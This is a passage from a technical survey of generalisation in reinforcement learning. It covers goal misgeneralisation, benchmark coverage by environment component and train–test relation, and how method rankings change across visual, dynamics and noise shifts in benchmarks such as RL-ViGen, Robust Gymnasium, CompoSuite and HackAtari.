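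The label also can't show how an agent failed, because it describes contexts, not behaviour. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether a path is more probable for an agent pursuing some goal or for an arbitrary policy with no goal. In a small gridworld, an agent that competently went to the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck had about 7%. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. In a game like CoinRun, researchers can instead record where the agent goes as well as its score, which is a workable substitute.

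### When training breaks the correlation only rarely

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies how many such levels an agent needs. It calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the substitute goal perfectly and still do badly on the real one. It describes a test by the share of distinguishing levels in training, α, and the larger share after deployment, β.

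In one of their environments, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return, so training only weakly penalizes this behavior. If the cheese is always elsewhere in the test mazes, the same mouse may fail almost every time.

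With ordinary training on randomly sampled mazes, the mouse kept going to the wrong place unless the cheese was away from its usual spot in at least about 10% of them. In a second environment, where the cheese was usually on a dish, it was enough for the cheese to be off the dish in 1% of cases, so the required share evidently depends on the task.

These results also show a weakness in the relation labels. Testing with the cheese outside the corner is extrapolation if the cheese is always in the corner during training, but interpolation if 1% of training mazes have it elsewhere, because training then covers those mazes. The mouse in the first environment fails in both cases. A label based only on which contexts training covers doesn't reflect a large change in how often they occur. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a similar problem with a real robot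 that learned from demonstrations to pull books from a shelf. Each of the two pulling motions was more common with one background colour but did not occur only with that colour.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train more often on high-regret levels, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. For a mouse that ignores the cheese, these are the distinguishing levels. All their regret-based methods worked in the corner environment at 1%. But the methods need a good estimate of the best possible return and must find or create some distinguishing levels. In a harder environment with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were poor. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another remedy, in which the agent keeps learning in the test levels without seeing rewards. That gives it data from the test environments, so the result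 isn't zero-shot.

### Which correlation the agent picks up

A correlation can also break when a test combines two familiar things for the first time. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 500 factual questions, which often need a web search, and 500 maths questions, which often need a Python program. In one version, every factual question carried a tag that looked like a web-index label. They then put the tag on maths questions. On one set of school maths problems, the model searched the web for 40.1% of problems with the tag and 0.9% without it.

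The model's accuracy was almost the same, at 83.0% and 84.4%, so a test of final answers would have missed most of the effect. Penalising unnecessary tool calls during training removed the effect. Attaching tags that suggested programming to the maths questions in training produced no comparable rise in unnecessary Python calls. Yang and colleagues note that the model improved at the factual questions but hardly at the maths, and suggest that it forms such shortcuts only for tools it has learned to use well. This is plausible, but they compared only one task that the model learned with one that it didn't. The tag's meaning also mattered, since programming tags on factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

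When several features identify the goal equally well, it is hard to predict which one an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes, tested each on 276 pairs of objects, and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. The choices were consistent enough that scores fitted to some of an agent's choices correctly predicted which object it would prefer in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

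Most of these agents had trained on two goals in sequence, and they often kept a preference for features of the first goal after training on the second. When the two goals shared a colour or a shape, reversing their order could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Two agents can therefore pursue different objects even when their training and test contexts are the same.

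## Counting what existing benchmarks test

Knowing which kinds of change existing benchmarks contain helps researchers choose one or decide what a new one should test. The largest count comes from a survey by Kirk and colleagues, which tabulates the components that vary in each of 55 environments. The totals in their text differ slightly from the table, so the figures below include a recount of its rows.

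### Which components vary

| Component | Total in the survey's text | Recount | Only this component varies (recount) | Built for zero-shot tests (recount) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 42 | 43 | 9 | 34 |
| Observation | 29 | 29 | 10 | 24 |
| Reward | 20 | 21 | 0 | 14 |
| Dynamics | 19 | 19 | 1 | 12 |

In the recount, more than one component also varies in 35 environments, rather than the 34 given in the text. The figure of 34 can't be right, because the text also lists 20 environments with a single varying component, which would bring the total to 54 instead of 55. These corrections are too small to change the general pattern that starting conditions and appearance vary much more often than physics or goals.

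The imbalance is larger among environments designed to test zero-shot generalisation. In the table's last column, Kirk and colleagues mark ten environments that weren't designed for this, although researchers could adapt them. Excluding these removes seven of the 19 environments with varying dynamics and seven of the 21 with varying rewards, but only five of the 29 with varying observations. One of the ten is RWRL, a set of control tasks. It is the only environment in the table where only the dynamics vary, so the table has no benchmark designed to test generalisation across dynamics alone.

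Kirk and colleagues attribute the imbalance to differences in engineering effort. Redrawing a scene or rearranging its objects is usually easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Changing the reward also requires a way to tell the agent its goal.

This explanation makes sense for games and gridworlds, where someone has to program each new rule. It fits physics simulators less well, because mass, friction and gravity are already adjustable numbers there. *Contextualize Me* reports that 99% of the 145 adjustable properties in CARL affect the dynamics, while only 4%, or about six, directly affect the reward. At least four of those must also affect the dynamics. The survey's table correctly marks CARL as varying all four components, but it doesn't show that far more properties affect the dynamics than the reward.

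### Components that vary together

In the recount, all 21 environments that vary the reward also vary the initial state. Only RWRL and Noisy MuJoCo vary the dynamics without varying the initial state, and Noisy MuJoCo also varies the observations. In the other environments that vary the reward or dynamics, a low score under the usual settings could come from the new goal or physics, or from an unfamiliar initial state. Researchers can often rule out the initial state as a cause by holding it fixed, but this departs from the usual protocol.

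These counts depend on the labelling choices described earlier. Counting the moving goals in MiniGrid and Procgen as reward changes would raise the total for reward, though both environments would still vary the initial state.

Five environments have all four labels: CARL, CausalWorld, MDP Playground, TextWorld and XLand. Kirk and colleagues think only CausalWorld, a robot-manipulation simulator, makes it easy to test all four at once. No single environment in the CARL collection varies everything, and XLand isn't open source. MDP Playground and TextWorld would need a lot of work to support a meaningful test of this kind.

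### What the table leaves out

The survey has no corresponding table for how test contexts relate to training contexts, partly because that relation depends on which contexts a researcher withholds and so isn't a property of the environment. Kirk and colleagues also found the existing protocols hard to sort any further, since each has its own motivation.

Their table does record what kinds of factor a researcher can control, and this limits the possible relations. A recount of that column gives three groups:

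- Eleven environments offer seeded generation alone, so a researcher can't choose the relation for any particular factor.
- Sixteen offer direct control, but only over unordered factors such as textures or game modes. A researcher can withhold a category or a combination of categories.
- Twenty-eight have at least one ordered factor, such as mass or the number of objects.

The table doesn't link each factor to a component, so we can't tell from it how many environments allow a test on, say, friction beyond the training range. For dynamics as a whole, at most 12 of the 19 environments allow extrapolation on an ordered factor, because the other seven have no ordered factor that the researcher can control.

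Kirk and colleagues identify one recurring protocol, in which the agent trains in a single context and is tested in many others. Their examples are DMC-Remastered, the Distracting Control Suite and KitchenShift, and they note that benchmarks of this type concentrate on visual changes. This protocol can only test extrapolation, because each factor has one training value and any different context must contain at least one new value. Training provides no range to interpolate within and no alternative values to recombine.

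### Visual tests from one training scene

Later visual benchmarks have kept this design. In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) argued that existing benchmarks covered too few tasks and too few kinds of change, and that researchers risked overfitting their methods to those benchmarks. Their own benchmark has five kinds of task (walking robots, robot arms, robot hands, driving and indoor navigation) and five kinds of change (appearance, lighting, camera view, scene structure and the robot's body). It supports 21 of the 25 possible pairings.

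RL-ViGen's main experiments cover far fewer combinations of task and environment change than the benchmark offers. They test changes in appearance and lighting in three kinds of task, but new camera views only with robot hands, new scene structures only in driving, and new bodies only with robot arms. A method "tested on RL-ViGen" may therefore not have been tested on, for example, a new camera angle while driving.

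Several of the tests also change more than one factor at once. The driving levels vary rain, road wetness and lighting together. The hard camera setting changes the camera's position, orientation and field of view. In the scene-structure test, agents trained on highways must drive on narrow roads, through tunnels and around roundabouts, in heavy rain at sunset. The road layout belongs to the initial state, and the rain changes the observations, so either could cause a failure.

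In the test of new bodies, the agent trains with the Panda robot arm and is tested with two others, the KUKA IIWA and the Kinova3. Yuan and colleagues chose a controller that keeps the number and meaning of the actions the same for every arm, so the agent doesn't face unfamiliar actions. They call this test visual generalisation because the arm fills much of the image. But a different arm may also move differently, so the label should also include dynamics.

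*VIGOR* (2026), a paper on a method for visual generalisation, separates the visual factors more carefully. It reports results on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control tasks, for seven types of distraction, tested one at a time at two levels of difficulty, and for an undistracted version. Readers can therefore see which types reduce performance. If the agent trains without distractions, however, this design still tests only extrapolation on observations.

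### When the disturbance is already present in training

A benchmark can support a kind of test that its own experiments don't include. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides over 60 tasks and a set of "disruptors" that can alter the agent's observed state, observed reward or actions, or the environment's dynamics and reward. A disruptor can add random noise, act as an adversary, or change the robot itself or its surroundings. The researcher chooses when it acts, for example at every step or only at intervals, and whether it acts throughout training or only during testing.

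This nominally covers almost every component, but not all of the evaluations are held-out tests. Gu and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Only "post-training" evaluation is a held-out test, because the disturbance first appears during testing. In "in-training" evaluation, the disturbance is also present during training, so the agent can practise with it.

Gu and colleagues' main experiments on changed dynamics are all in-training. These include a four-legged robot with varying gravity and wind, and a one-legged robot with varying torso and foot lengths. They define one of their categories, "internal dynamic shift", as a variation between training and testing, but the experiments that illustrate it apply the shift in both phases. These experiments can test whether an algorithm learns well in a changing environment, but not whether it copes with physics it didn't encounter in training.

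The post-training results in the main text cover only Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15, added to either the observed state or the action of a simulated running robot. The agent trained without this noise, so both tests are extrapolation on one factor. Noise on the observed state is an observation change, and noise on the action can be classified as a dynamics change.

Two of the robot-arm tasks could also be used to test new combinations. In one, the distance to a door varies with the height of its handle, and in the other, an object's position varies with its colour. A researcher could train an agent with these links in place and remove them in the test. However, the published runs are again in-training tests.

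### Three ways to withhold robot tasks

CompoSuite, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks from 2022, is designed mainly to test new combinations. According to *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025), each task combines one of four arms, one of four objects, one of four obstacle settings and one of four objectives, which gives 256 tasks. For example, an arm might have to push a plate past a wall or put a dumbbell in a bin.

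The objective determines the reward function, regardless of the arm, object or obstacle. By the definitions used here, the arm mainly changes the dynamics and the obstacle mainly changes the initial state. The agent receives positions and speeds instead of pictures, along with an indicator of the task's four elements, so its input always identifies the objective.

*Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues, 2023) provides a million recorded steps for each task and fixed lists of training and test tasks. The agent learns only from the recordings and is then tested on tasks for which it had none. Kirk and colleagues had asked for benchmarks that combine learning from recordings with zero-shot tests, because existing benchmarks for learning from recordings didn't measure generalisation to new contexts.

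Two of the published splits and one from *A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) test new combinations of familiar elements, but they withhold very different amounts from training.

| Split | Training tasks | Test tasks | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 224 | 32 | Particular combinations of four elements |
| Panda arm with a wall in front of the object | 240 | 16 | One pair of elements |
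| Restricted | 56 | 63 | Almost every pairing of one element with the others |

The uniform split is the mildest. Each of a task's four elements has three alternatives, so 12 other tasks differ from it in exactly one element. The training set contains 224 of the 256 tasks, including, for an average test task, between ten and eleven of those 12. The agent has probably practised with the same arm, object and obstacle, but with a different objective.

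In the second split, the Panda arm and the wall in front of the object each appear in 48 training tasks, but never together. This split tests recombination more clearly because the researchers know exactly which pair is new.

The restricted split is much harder. If the selected element is the IIWA arm, training includes one task with that arm and 55 with other arms, and the test covers the other 63 IIWA tasks. The object, obstacle and objective all differ from those in the arm's single training task in 27 of these, two of the three differ in another 27, and only one differs in the remaining nine. All 63 count as combinatorial interpolation because the arm appeared in training, but it appeared in only one task, so the test is close to extrapolation.

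Hussing and colleagues also offer a version of the 224-task split in which only 76 training tasks have expert recordings and the other 148 have recordings from weaker agents. This changes the quality of the training data but not the relation between training and test tasks.

None of these splits withholds an element entirely. A researcher could easily train on three arms and test on the fourth, which would be extrapolation on an unordered factor. However, the indicator for the fourth arm would never have been switched on in training, so the agent would face both a new arm and an input it had never learned to use.

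### New rewards with no training rewards

Another group of tests changes the reward but keeps the robot and its physics the same. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) uses ExORL, a collection of recordings of agents exploring without a particular task. The learner trains on these recordings for four simulated bodies or settings and is then tested on 16 tasks. *TD-JEPA* (2025) similarly tests one body on several tasks, such as walking, running and flipping. It also uses nine settings from OGBench, a benchmark of goal-reaching tasks, with five tasks in each.

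These tests come closer to isolating the reward than anything in the survey's table. But the labels "interpolation" and "extrapolation" don't apply in the usual way, because the agent doesn't train on a set of task rewards, so there is no training range for a new reward to fall inside or outside. For a goal-reaching task, we could ask whether the recordings include the goal state, but that concerns which states the data cover, much like the distinction between reachable and unreachable states.

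The agent also has to find out what the new task is. In *TD-JEPA*'s tests, it infers the task from the reward function. *TD-JEPA* adds 1 to every reward during this inference and reports that doing so significantly improves performance. How testers communicate the task is therefore part of the protocol, and two scores on the same tasks may not be comparable if the testers communicated them differently.

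### Benchmarks by cell

The table below sorts these tests, and several from earlier sections, by component and relation. It shows what researchers tested, not everything their environments allow. The placements are inferences from the published set-ups, since few of the researchers used these labels.

| Component | Interpolation | New combination | Extrapolation, one factor | Extrapolation, several factors |
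|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | None | CompoSuite (obstacle) | CARL Pendulum (starting speed) | RL-ViGen (road layout, together with weather) |
| Observation | None | None | *VIGOR* (one distraction type); Robust Gymnasium (noisy observed state) | Distracting Control Suite; RL-ViGen (weather, hard camera setting) |
| Dynamics | Packer and colleagues; CARL CartPole; *Dreaming of Many Worlds* | CARL CartPole; CompoSuite (arm) | CARL Pendulum; *Dreaming of Many Worlds*; Robust Gymnasium (noisy actions); RL-ViGen (new arm, which also looks different) | Packer and colleagues; CARL CartPole; *Dreaming of Many Worlds* |
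| Reward | None | CompoSuite (objective) | CoinRun with the coin moved | None |

Three benchmarks don't fit in any cell. Procgen's seeds mix all the relations, while ExORL and OGBench have no training rewards to compare with the test rewards.

The dynamics row is the fullest, even though dynamics was the least common component in the survey's count. This is because physical properties are usually numbers, which researchers can set inside or outside the training range. There are more visual benchmarks, but they are less varied because they often start from one training scene.

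CARL CartPole is the only environment here whose published test covers interpolation, new combinations and extrapolation in a single design. *Contextualize Me* adopts the survey's protocols for this test, but both factors it varies affect the dynamics, so the experiment fills only one row of the table.

An entry of "None" means only that none of these dozen benchmarks and experiments clearly contains such a test. For example, Yang and colleagues did test a new combination with the observation tags in their tool-use experiment, but they used a language model and not a shared benchmark. Even filled cells can have little coverage, since the entries for CARL Pendulum and CoinRun come from individual experiments.

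Some of the empty cells could be filled using existing simulators. The Distracting Control Suite has adjustable camera angles, so a researcher could train on two ranges of angles and test in the gap between them. CARL's Fetch task, in which a robot has to reach a target area, has an adjustable target distance. Training on near and far targets and testing on those in between would test interpolation on the reward. To fill these cells, someone would need to publish a choice of training and test contexts that other groups can reuse.

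### Which changes researchers test their methods on

The survey also sorts methods by the kind of variation their creators tested them on. Counting the methods under each kind gives a second measure of how much attention it gets. There are 72 entries if variants from the same paper count once, and many appear under more than one component.

| Component | Environments, of 55 (recount) | Methods, of 72 (recount) |
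|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 43 | 33 |
| Observation | 29 | 27 |
| Dynamics | 19 | 25 |
| Reward | 21 | 8 |

Another three methods are listed only under "all", and including them brings the number for reward to 11. Reward is the clear outlier either way. It varies in slightly more environments than dynamics does, but researchers tested about three times as many methods on dynamics, so a shortage of environments can't fully explain the difference.

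Part of the difference comes from robotics. Many of the methods for dynamics aim to move a policy from a simulator to a real robot, where the physics is bound to differ. Some researchers vary a simulator's physics themselves instead of using a standard benchmark. Of the 25 methods, 13 adapt quickly to their surroundings and five randomise the simulator during training.

Five of the eight methods for reward are also fast-adaptation methods, designed mainly to improve over several episodes. Of the other three, two use large pretrained language models to interpret new instructions, and the third is MuZero, which plans with a learned model of its environment. So when the survey appeared, there was very little work on agents that had to pursue a new goal well in their first episode.

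Kirk and colleagues write that non-visual changes are less studied than visual ones, and point out that researchers can borrow methods for images from computer vision. Ten of the 27 methods for observations rely on data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the input. But their tables list more methods under initial state than under observation, so the claim that non-visual changes are less studied fits some components less well than others.

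However, the boundary between those two columns isn't reliable. Kirk and colleagues say that Prioritized Level Replay, which changes how often each level appears in training, and Phasic Policy Gradient, a variant of PPO, both improve results on Procgen. Yet they list the first under initial state only and the second under both initial state and observation. Such choices could easily account for a difference of six methods between the columns, but the gap between reward and everything else is too large to be explained this way.

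The figure for reward is also the most likely to be out of date. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* compares its method with several others that learn from recorded data and then adapt to new rewards. Some of these methods date from 2024 and 2025, too late for the survey to have included them.

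## Results when observations or dynamics change

Experiments that change several components, or apply the same change to different degrees, suggest that success in one cell often doesn't predict success in another. This matters because researchers rarely test a method in more than a few cells. The ranking of methods can even reverse between two tests with the same label.

### New colours and new cameras

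In RL-ViGen's Adroit tasks, a simulated robot hand opens a door, uses a hammer or turns a pen. The agents train with one scene and one camera, then are tested without further training on new colours, a moving video background with moving lights, or a new camera view. The table shows the success rates that Wibowo and colleagues compiled for the hard version of each test, as percentages averaged over the three tasks.

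| Method | End of training | New colours | Moving background | New camera view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 | 56 | 16 |
| SRM | 67 | 37 | 34 | 13 |
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 32 | 51 |
| SVEA | 51 | 23 | 20 | 10 |
| CURL | 86 | 1 | Near 0 | 23 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 1 | 22 |

PIE-G beats SGQN by 28 percentage points with new colours but loses to it by 35 with a new camera view. Someone who tested only colours would choose the wrong method for a robot whose camera might move.

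Yuan and colleagues, who created RL-ViGen, suggest that starting from a network already trained on ImageNet photographs may help PIE-G pick out fine detail in unfamiliar colours. They also suggest that SGQN may be more sensitive to shapes and relative positions because it learns which pixels matter most to its decisions. CURL and VRL3 fail with new colours, but both succeed 61% of the time in the easier camera test. Yuan and colleagues attribute this success to training on randomly shifted images, which look a little like the view from a camera that has moved. These explanations are plausible, but the methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one feature.

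It is less clear that the component that changed explains the reversal. Wibowo and colleagues classify new colours as a change in the initial state, the moving background as a change in dynamics and the new camera as a change in observation. The top four methods rank in the same order on the first two tests, even though this scheme assigns those tests to different components. Under the convention of Kirk and colleagues, all three tests change the observation, so the ranking differs between tests that change the same component. We could not have predicted from either set of labels which two tests would agree.

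### Why a small loss can mislead

The test scores come from Yuan and colleagues' results, but the scores at the end of training are approximate. Wibowo and colleagues read them off the published learning curves with digitising software and averaged the last 10% of training. They then calculated each method's relative loss:

loss = (training score − test score) / training score

For PIE-G with hard colour changes, the loss is (86 − 60)/86, or about 30%. These losses are rough because the training score is not from a matched test in the original scene. Wibowo and colleagues don't infer statistical significance from them. The reversal between PIE-G and SGQN appears in the test scores themselves, so it doesn't depend on the curves.

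Relative loss has the same weakness as the generalisation gap. In RL-ViGen's driving test on new road layouts, DrQ loses 58% of its return, while every other method loses more than 80%. But DrQ's return in training was only 38, when five of the other six methods reached about 90. On the new roads its return is 16, only slightly higher than the 13 of another method, SRM, which lost 86%. Wibowo and colleagues describe DrQ as retaining its performance more consistently than the others. Yuan and colleagues suspect that it had collapsed into responding to different images in much the same way, which would also produce consistent scores.

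Training scores are also a poor guide to generalisation. VRL3 has the highest training score on the hand tasks but never succeeds with hard colour changes. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) reported that choosing algorithms by training return leads to the wrong choice when the goal is generalisation.

### Larger changes and other tasks

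The ranking of methods can also depend on the size of the change. RL-ViGen includes tasks in which simulated Unitree robots stand and walk under lighting and object colours that differ from training. In the easy version, SVEA has the highest return (343) and PIE-G is fourth (260). In the hard version, PIE-G is first (224) and SVEA second (202), while SGQN falls from second (332) to fourth (131). Yuan and colleagues note that the robot's colour in the hard version is close to that of its surroundings, which may prevent SGQN from finding the robot's outline. "Easy" and "hard" are specific to each task, so a hard colour change and a hard camera change needn't be equally severe.

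A method's large advantage under one change can almost disappear under another. In the robot-arm tasks, PIE-G has a return of 305 with new backgrounds, compared with 48 for DrQ-v2. When the agents have to control a different arm, the returns are 103 and 76, and the other five methods fall between them or tie with PIE-G. All seven methods had returns above 400 in training. They rank in a similar order in both tests, but the order matters much less with a different arm because they all do badly.

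Yuan and colleagues' main text describes the weather in the test on new roads as heavy rain at sunset, but their appendix states that it was the same as in training. Even if it did rain, the weather probably wasn't the main cause of failure. On familiar roads in rain at sunset, SVEA earned 65 and SRM earned 63, compared with 3 and 13 on the new roads. It's unclear whether the new roads allow equally high returns, because the comparison doesn't include an agent trained on them.

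RL-ViGen is good evidence that a method's strengths vary with the kind of visual change, but only for extrapolation.

### Noise in observations and actions

Robust Gymnasium allows a more direct comparison between components, because it can add noise to different parts of the same task. Gu and colleagues trained PPO without noise on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot has to run, and the agent's average return without noise was 5751. They then added zero-mean random noise only during testing.

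| Where the noise enters | Return with standard deviation 0.10 | Return with standard deviation 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed state | 901 | 616 |
| Action | 3790 | 3072 |

With noise of 0.10, the agent loses 84% of its return when the noise is on the observation and 34% when it is on the action. This difference doesn't establish that observation changes are harder than dynamics changes, because the sizes of the two noises aren't comparable. Each of HalfCheetah's six motor commands lies between −1 and 1, so 0.10 is 5% of the available range. The observation contains 17 positions, angles and speeds in different units. An error of 0.10 radians in a joint angle is almost six degrees, while an error of 0.10 in the speed of a fast-moving joint may hardly matter.

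Observation noise also passes through the policy, which can amplify it. A short calculation, which is not in either paper, illustrates the effect. Let Jᵢⱼ be the amount by which command i changes when reading j increases by one unit. If every reading has independent noise with a small standard deviation σ, the resulting noise in command i has a standard deviation of about

σ √(Jᵢ₁² + Jᵢ₂² + … + Jᵢ₁₇²)

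If every J were 1, this would be σ√17, or about 4.1σ. Observation noise of 0.10 would then disturb the motors about as much as action noise of 0.41. The real sensitivities depend on the policy and on what the robot is doing, so the same observation noise can disturb two agents by very different amounts.

Disturbances from the same range can reduce performance by different amounts, even when they affect the same component. Gu and colleagues used a language model to choose disturbances to the observed state of Ant, a four-legged robot controlled by PPO. The model received the task, the current state and the reward, and its disturbances had to stay between 0.2 and 0.8. These disturbances reduced performance more than random noise from the same range did. Disturbing the state every 100 steps also reduced performance more than disturbing it every 500 steps.

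Noise is only one way for a sensor or a motor to change. Zhao and colleagues separate it from lasting differences between environments. In their model, the observation o, the force the motors actually apply u and the next state s′ are drawn from normal distributions:

o ~ N(f(s; θ_f), σ_o)
u ~ N(g(a; θ_g), σ_u)
s′ ~ N(h(s, u; θ_h), σ_s)

The θ values describe lasting properties, such as the type of camera, the wear in a motor or the robot's mass, and the σ values set the amount of noise. Both can belong to the context, unlike the individual random errors. Gu and colleagues changed only the amount of noise in these tests. An agent with memory could reduce the effect of zero-mean noise by averaging several readings, but averaging wouldn't correct a sensor that always reads two degrees too high. The HalfCheetah scores are therefore weak evidence about how agents handle miscalibrated sensors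 or worn motors.

Gu and colleagues also trained agents with noise added to the rewards, then tested them without it. These agents earned 6812 with noise of 0.10 and 6351 with noise of 0.15, which is 18% and 10% more than the agent trained on clean rewards. All three agents were tested in the same environment, so the result shows how noisy rewards affect learning, not how agents respond to a changed test environment. Adding the noise during testing instead would not have been useful, because it would not have changed the trained policy's behaviour, and noise with a mean of zero would not have changed its average return either.

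### Physical changes that the agent can see

A physical change can also alter what the agent sees, and the two effects are hard to separate if the agent receives only images. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* trained Dreamer agents once with numerical readings and once with images. The table shows the agents' scores outside the training range, with one factor varied at a time. As before, 0 matches random play and 1 matches an expert. "Default" agents trained in one environment, while "varied" agents trained in many and received the context as a direct input to several parts of their learned model.

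| Task and factor | Default, readings | Default, images | Varied, readings | Varied, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, gravity | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CartPole, pole length | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Walker, gravity | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Walker, motor strength | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The type of input matters much more for pole length than for gravity or motor strength, which aren't directly visible. Even agents trained on a single pole length balance unfamiliar poles almost perfectly with numerical readings, but with images they do barely better than random play. They probably misread images that contain an unfamiliar pole. The change in physics can't be the main difficulty, since the same way of pushing the cart still works.

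The researchers also found direct evidence of misreading when they had the learned models reconstruct images of a pole longer than any in training. A model that received the context only as part of its observation drew the longest pole it had trained on. The model that received the context as a direct input to several of its parts added pixels to the top of the pole.

Changing the pole length at test time is usually labelled a dynamics change. That is correct for agents that receive numerical readings, but for agents that receive images it changes both the dynamics and the observations, and the change in observations seems to cause most of the failure. Two studies using the same simulator and range of pole lengths could therefore reach opposite conclusions about robustness to dynamics if one gives its agents readings and the other gives them images.

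The best method can also differ between interpolation and extrapolation. In the earlier comparison on Walker with numerical readings, hiding the context led to better extrapolation than supplying it. A third method, which adds the context to the observation, gives results between the two.

| Context during training and testing | Both factors inside the range | Both factors outside |
|---|---|---|
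| Supplied to several parts of the model | 0.982 | 0.677 |
| Added to the observation | 0.972 | 0.727 |
| Hidden | 0.966 | 0.764 |

The methods rank in the opposite order outside the training range. The differences inside the range are tiny and could be due to chance, but the interpolation scores would still not have helped in choosing a method for extrapolation. With images instead of readings, the agents without context came last of the three outside the range, scoring 0.666, so the best choice also depends on the input.

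These experiments separate interpolation from extrapolation well, but they cover only two tasks and variants of one algorithm. The expert scores are also approximate, because the researchers trained experts for selected contexts and used the nearest one as the reference for each test. A score of 0.7 might therefore be slightly too high or too low for a particular context.

### Atari games that became easier

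An agent may perform poorly in a changed environment simply because the new task is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to rule this out by making Atari games easier. Their collection of modified games, HackAtari, alters values in a game's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the cars stop moving. In Kangaroo, the monkeys and falling coconuts disappear. Other versions change only colours, or move the shields in Space Invaders by one to three pixels.

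The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, each on a single version, so every test with a new value is extrapolation. Stopping the cars changes the dynamics, changing the colours changes the observations, and shifting the shields changes the initial state. Across about 30 altered versions of 17 games, every type of agent did worse overall than in the original games.

About 130 people played 15 of the games for comparison. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had a new layout. IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary deep-learning agents, lost more than half its performance in ten of the 15 games.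 Its average across the larger set of altered games was still better than human because its original scores were so high.

Some agents received a list of objects and their properties instead of the raw image. Colour changes had very little effect on them, but most gameplay changes still caused large losses. This is the clearest example here of success on one component not carrying over to another. The difference is partly due to the design, because extracting the objects removes much of the visual variation before the agent decides anything, but doesn't protect it against cars that stop or enemies that behave differently. The object-based agents that used decision trees did better than the rest, losing less than 30% in nine of the 15 games.

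An agent can fail when a game becomes easier, and Pong illustrates a possible reason. The computer opponent normally follows the ball up and down, so its paddle is a good clue to the ball's height. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that agents use this clue and do worse without it. In one HackAtari version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This is formally a change in dynamics, but an agent could fail because a correlation it relied on no longer holds, much like the agents in the T-shaped maze that had stopped using the coloured signal.

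The comparison with people is uneven. People always played the altered game last, after 25 to 30 minutes of practice, and could keep learning during the 15 minutes they played it, whereas the agents could not learn from the altered games. Blüml and colleagues also chose the 15 games partly because most agents did worse in them, so the results can't show how often agents fail when a game becomes easier. They do show that agents' scores can drop even when a game doesn't become harder by human standards.

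Human scores are an incomplete check on difficulty because a game can seem easier to a person and still be hard for a particular algorithm to learn, as the version of Amidar with fewer enemies was. Training new agents in the altered Atari games would help to distinguish difficulty in learning from poor generalisation.

### When the agent keeps learning

Wibowo and colleagues tested five kinds of change in a single gridworld. The agent has to reach a target in a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles, and it sees only the area around it. DQN, A2C and PPO each trained for 250 episodes before one part of the environment or policy changed. Because the agents then continued learning for another 150 episodes, the experiment measures adaptation rather than zero-shot generalisation.

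The table shows the percentage success rate after each change, averaged over five independent runs. Before the changes, DQN succeeded in 96% of episodes, A2C in 81% and PPO in 73%.

| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state: the agent starts on the right instead of at the bottom | 55 | 72 | 59 |
| Observation: the agent's view shifts by one cell in both directions | 44 | 56 | 76 |
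| Dynamics: the obstacles move | 80 | 59 | 46 |
| Reward: obstacles cost less and each move costs more | 75 | 63 | 68 |
| Policy implementation: rounding affects the choice of action | 87 | 82 | 81 |

DQN does best when the obstacles start to move and worst when the view shifts, while PPO does the reverse. This is the most direct evidence that the algorithms' ranking depends on which component changes, because everything else in the gridworld stays the same. But results varied widely between runs, and Wibowo and colleagues note that several differences between the algorithms are small relative to that variation. With only five runs, the large contrast between DQN and PPO deserves more weight than a difference of a few points.

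PPO's success rate rose slightly after the view shifted, from 73% to 76%. PPO was still improving when the change occurred, so some of the later successes probably reflect continued learning, and the rise doesn't show that the change was harmless. The experiment also used only one size of each change, so it can't show that a shifted view is generally harder for DQN than moving obstacles. A smaller shift or faster obstacles might have reversed the result.

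The reward change shows how this differs from a zero-shot test. The penalty for hitting an obstacle fell from 10 to 1, while the penalty for each move rose from 0.0001 to 0.1. An agent that continues learning can respond to the new incentives. If the researchers had stopped training before the change, the policies would have behaved exactly as before.

Wibowo and colleagues also combine several measurements into a shift adaptation score:

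SAS = √(Z_final × Z_end) / [1 + (T_rec/H_post)(1 − Δ_rec)(1 − Z_end)]

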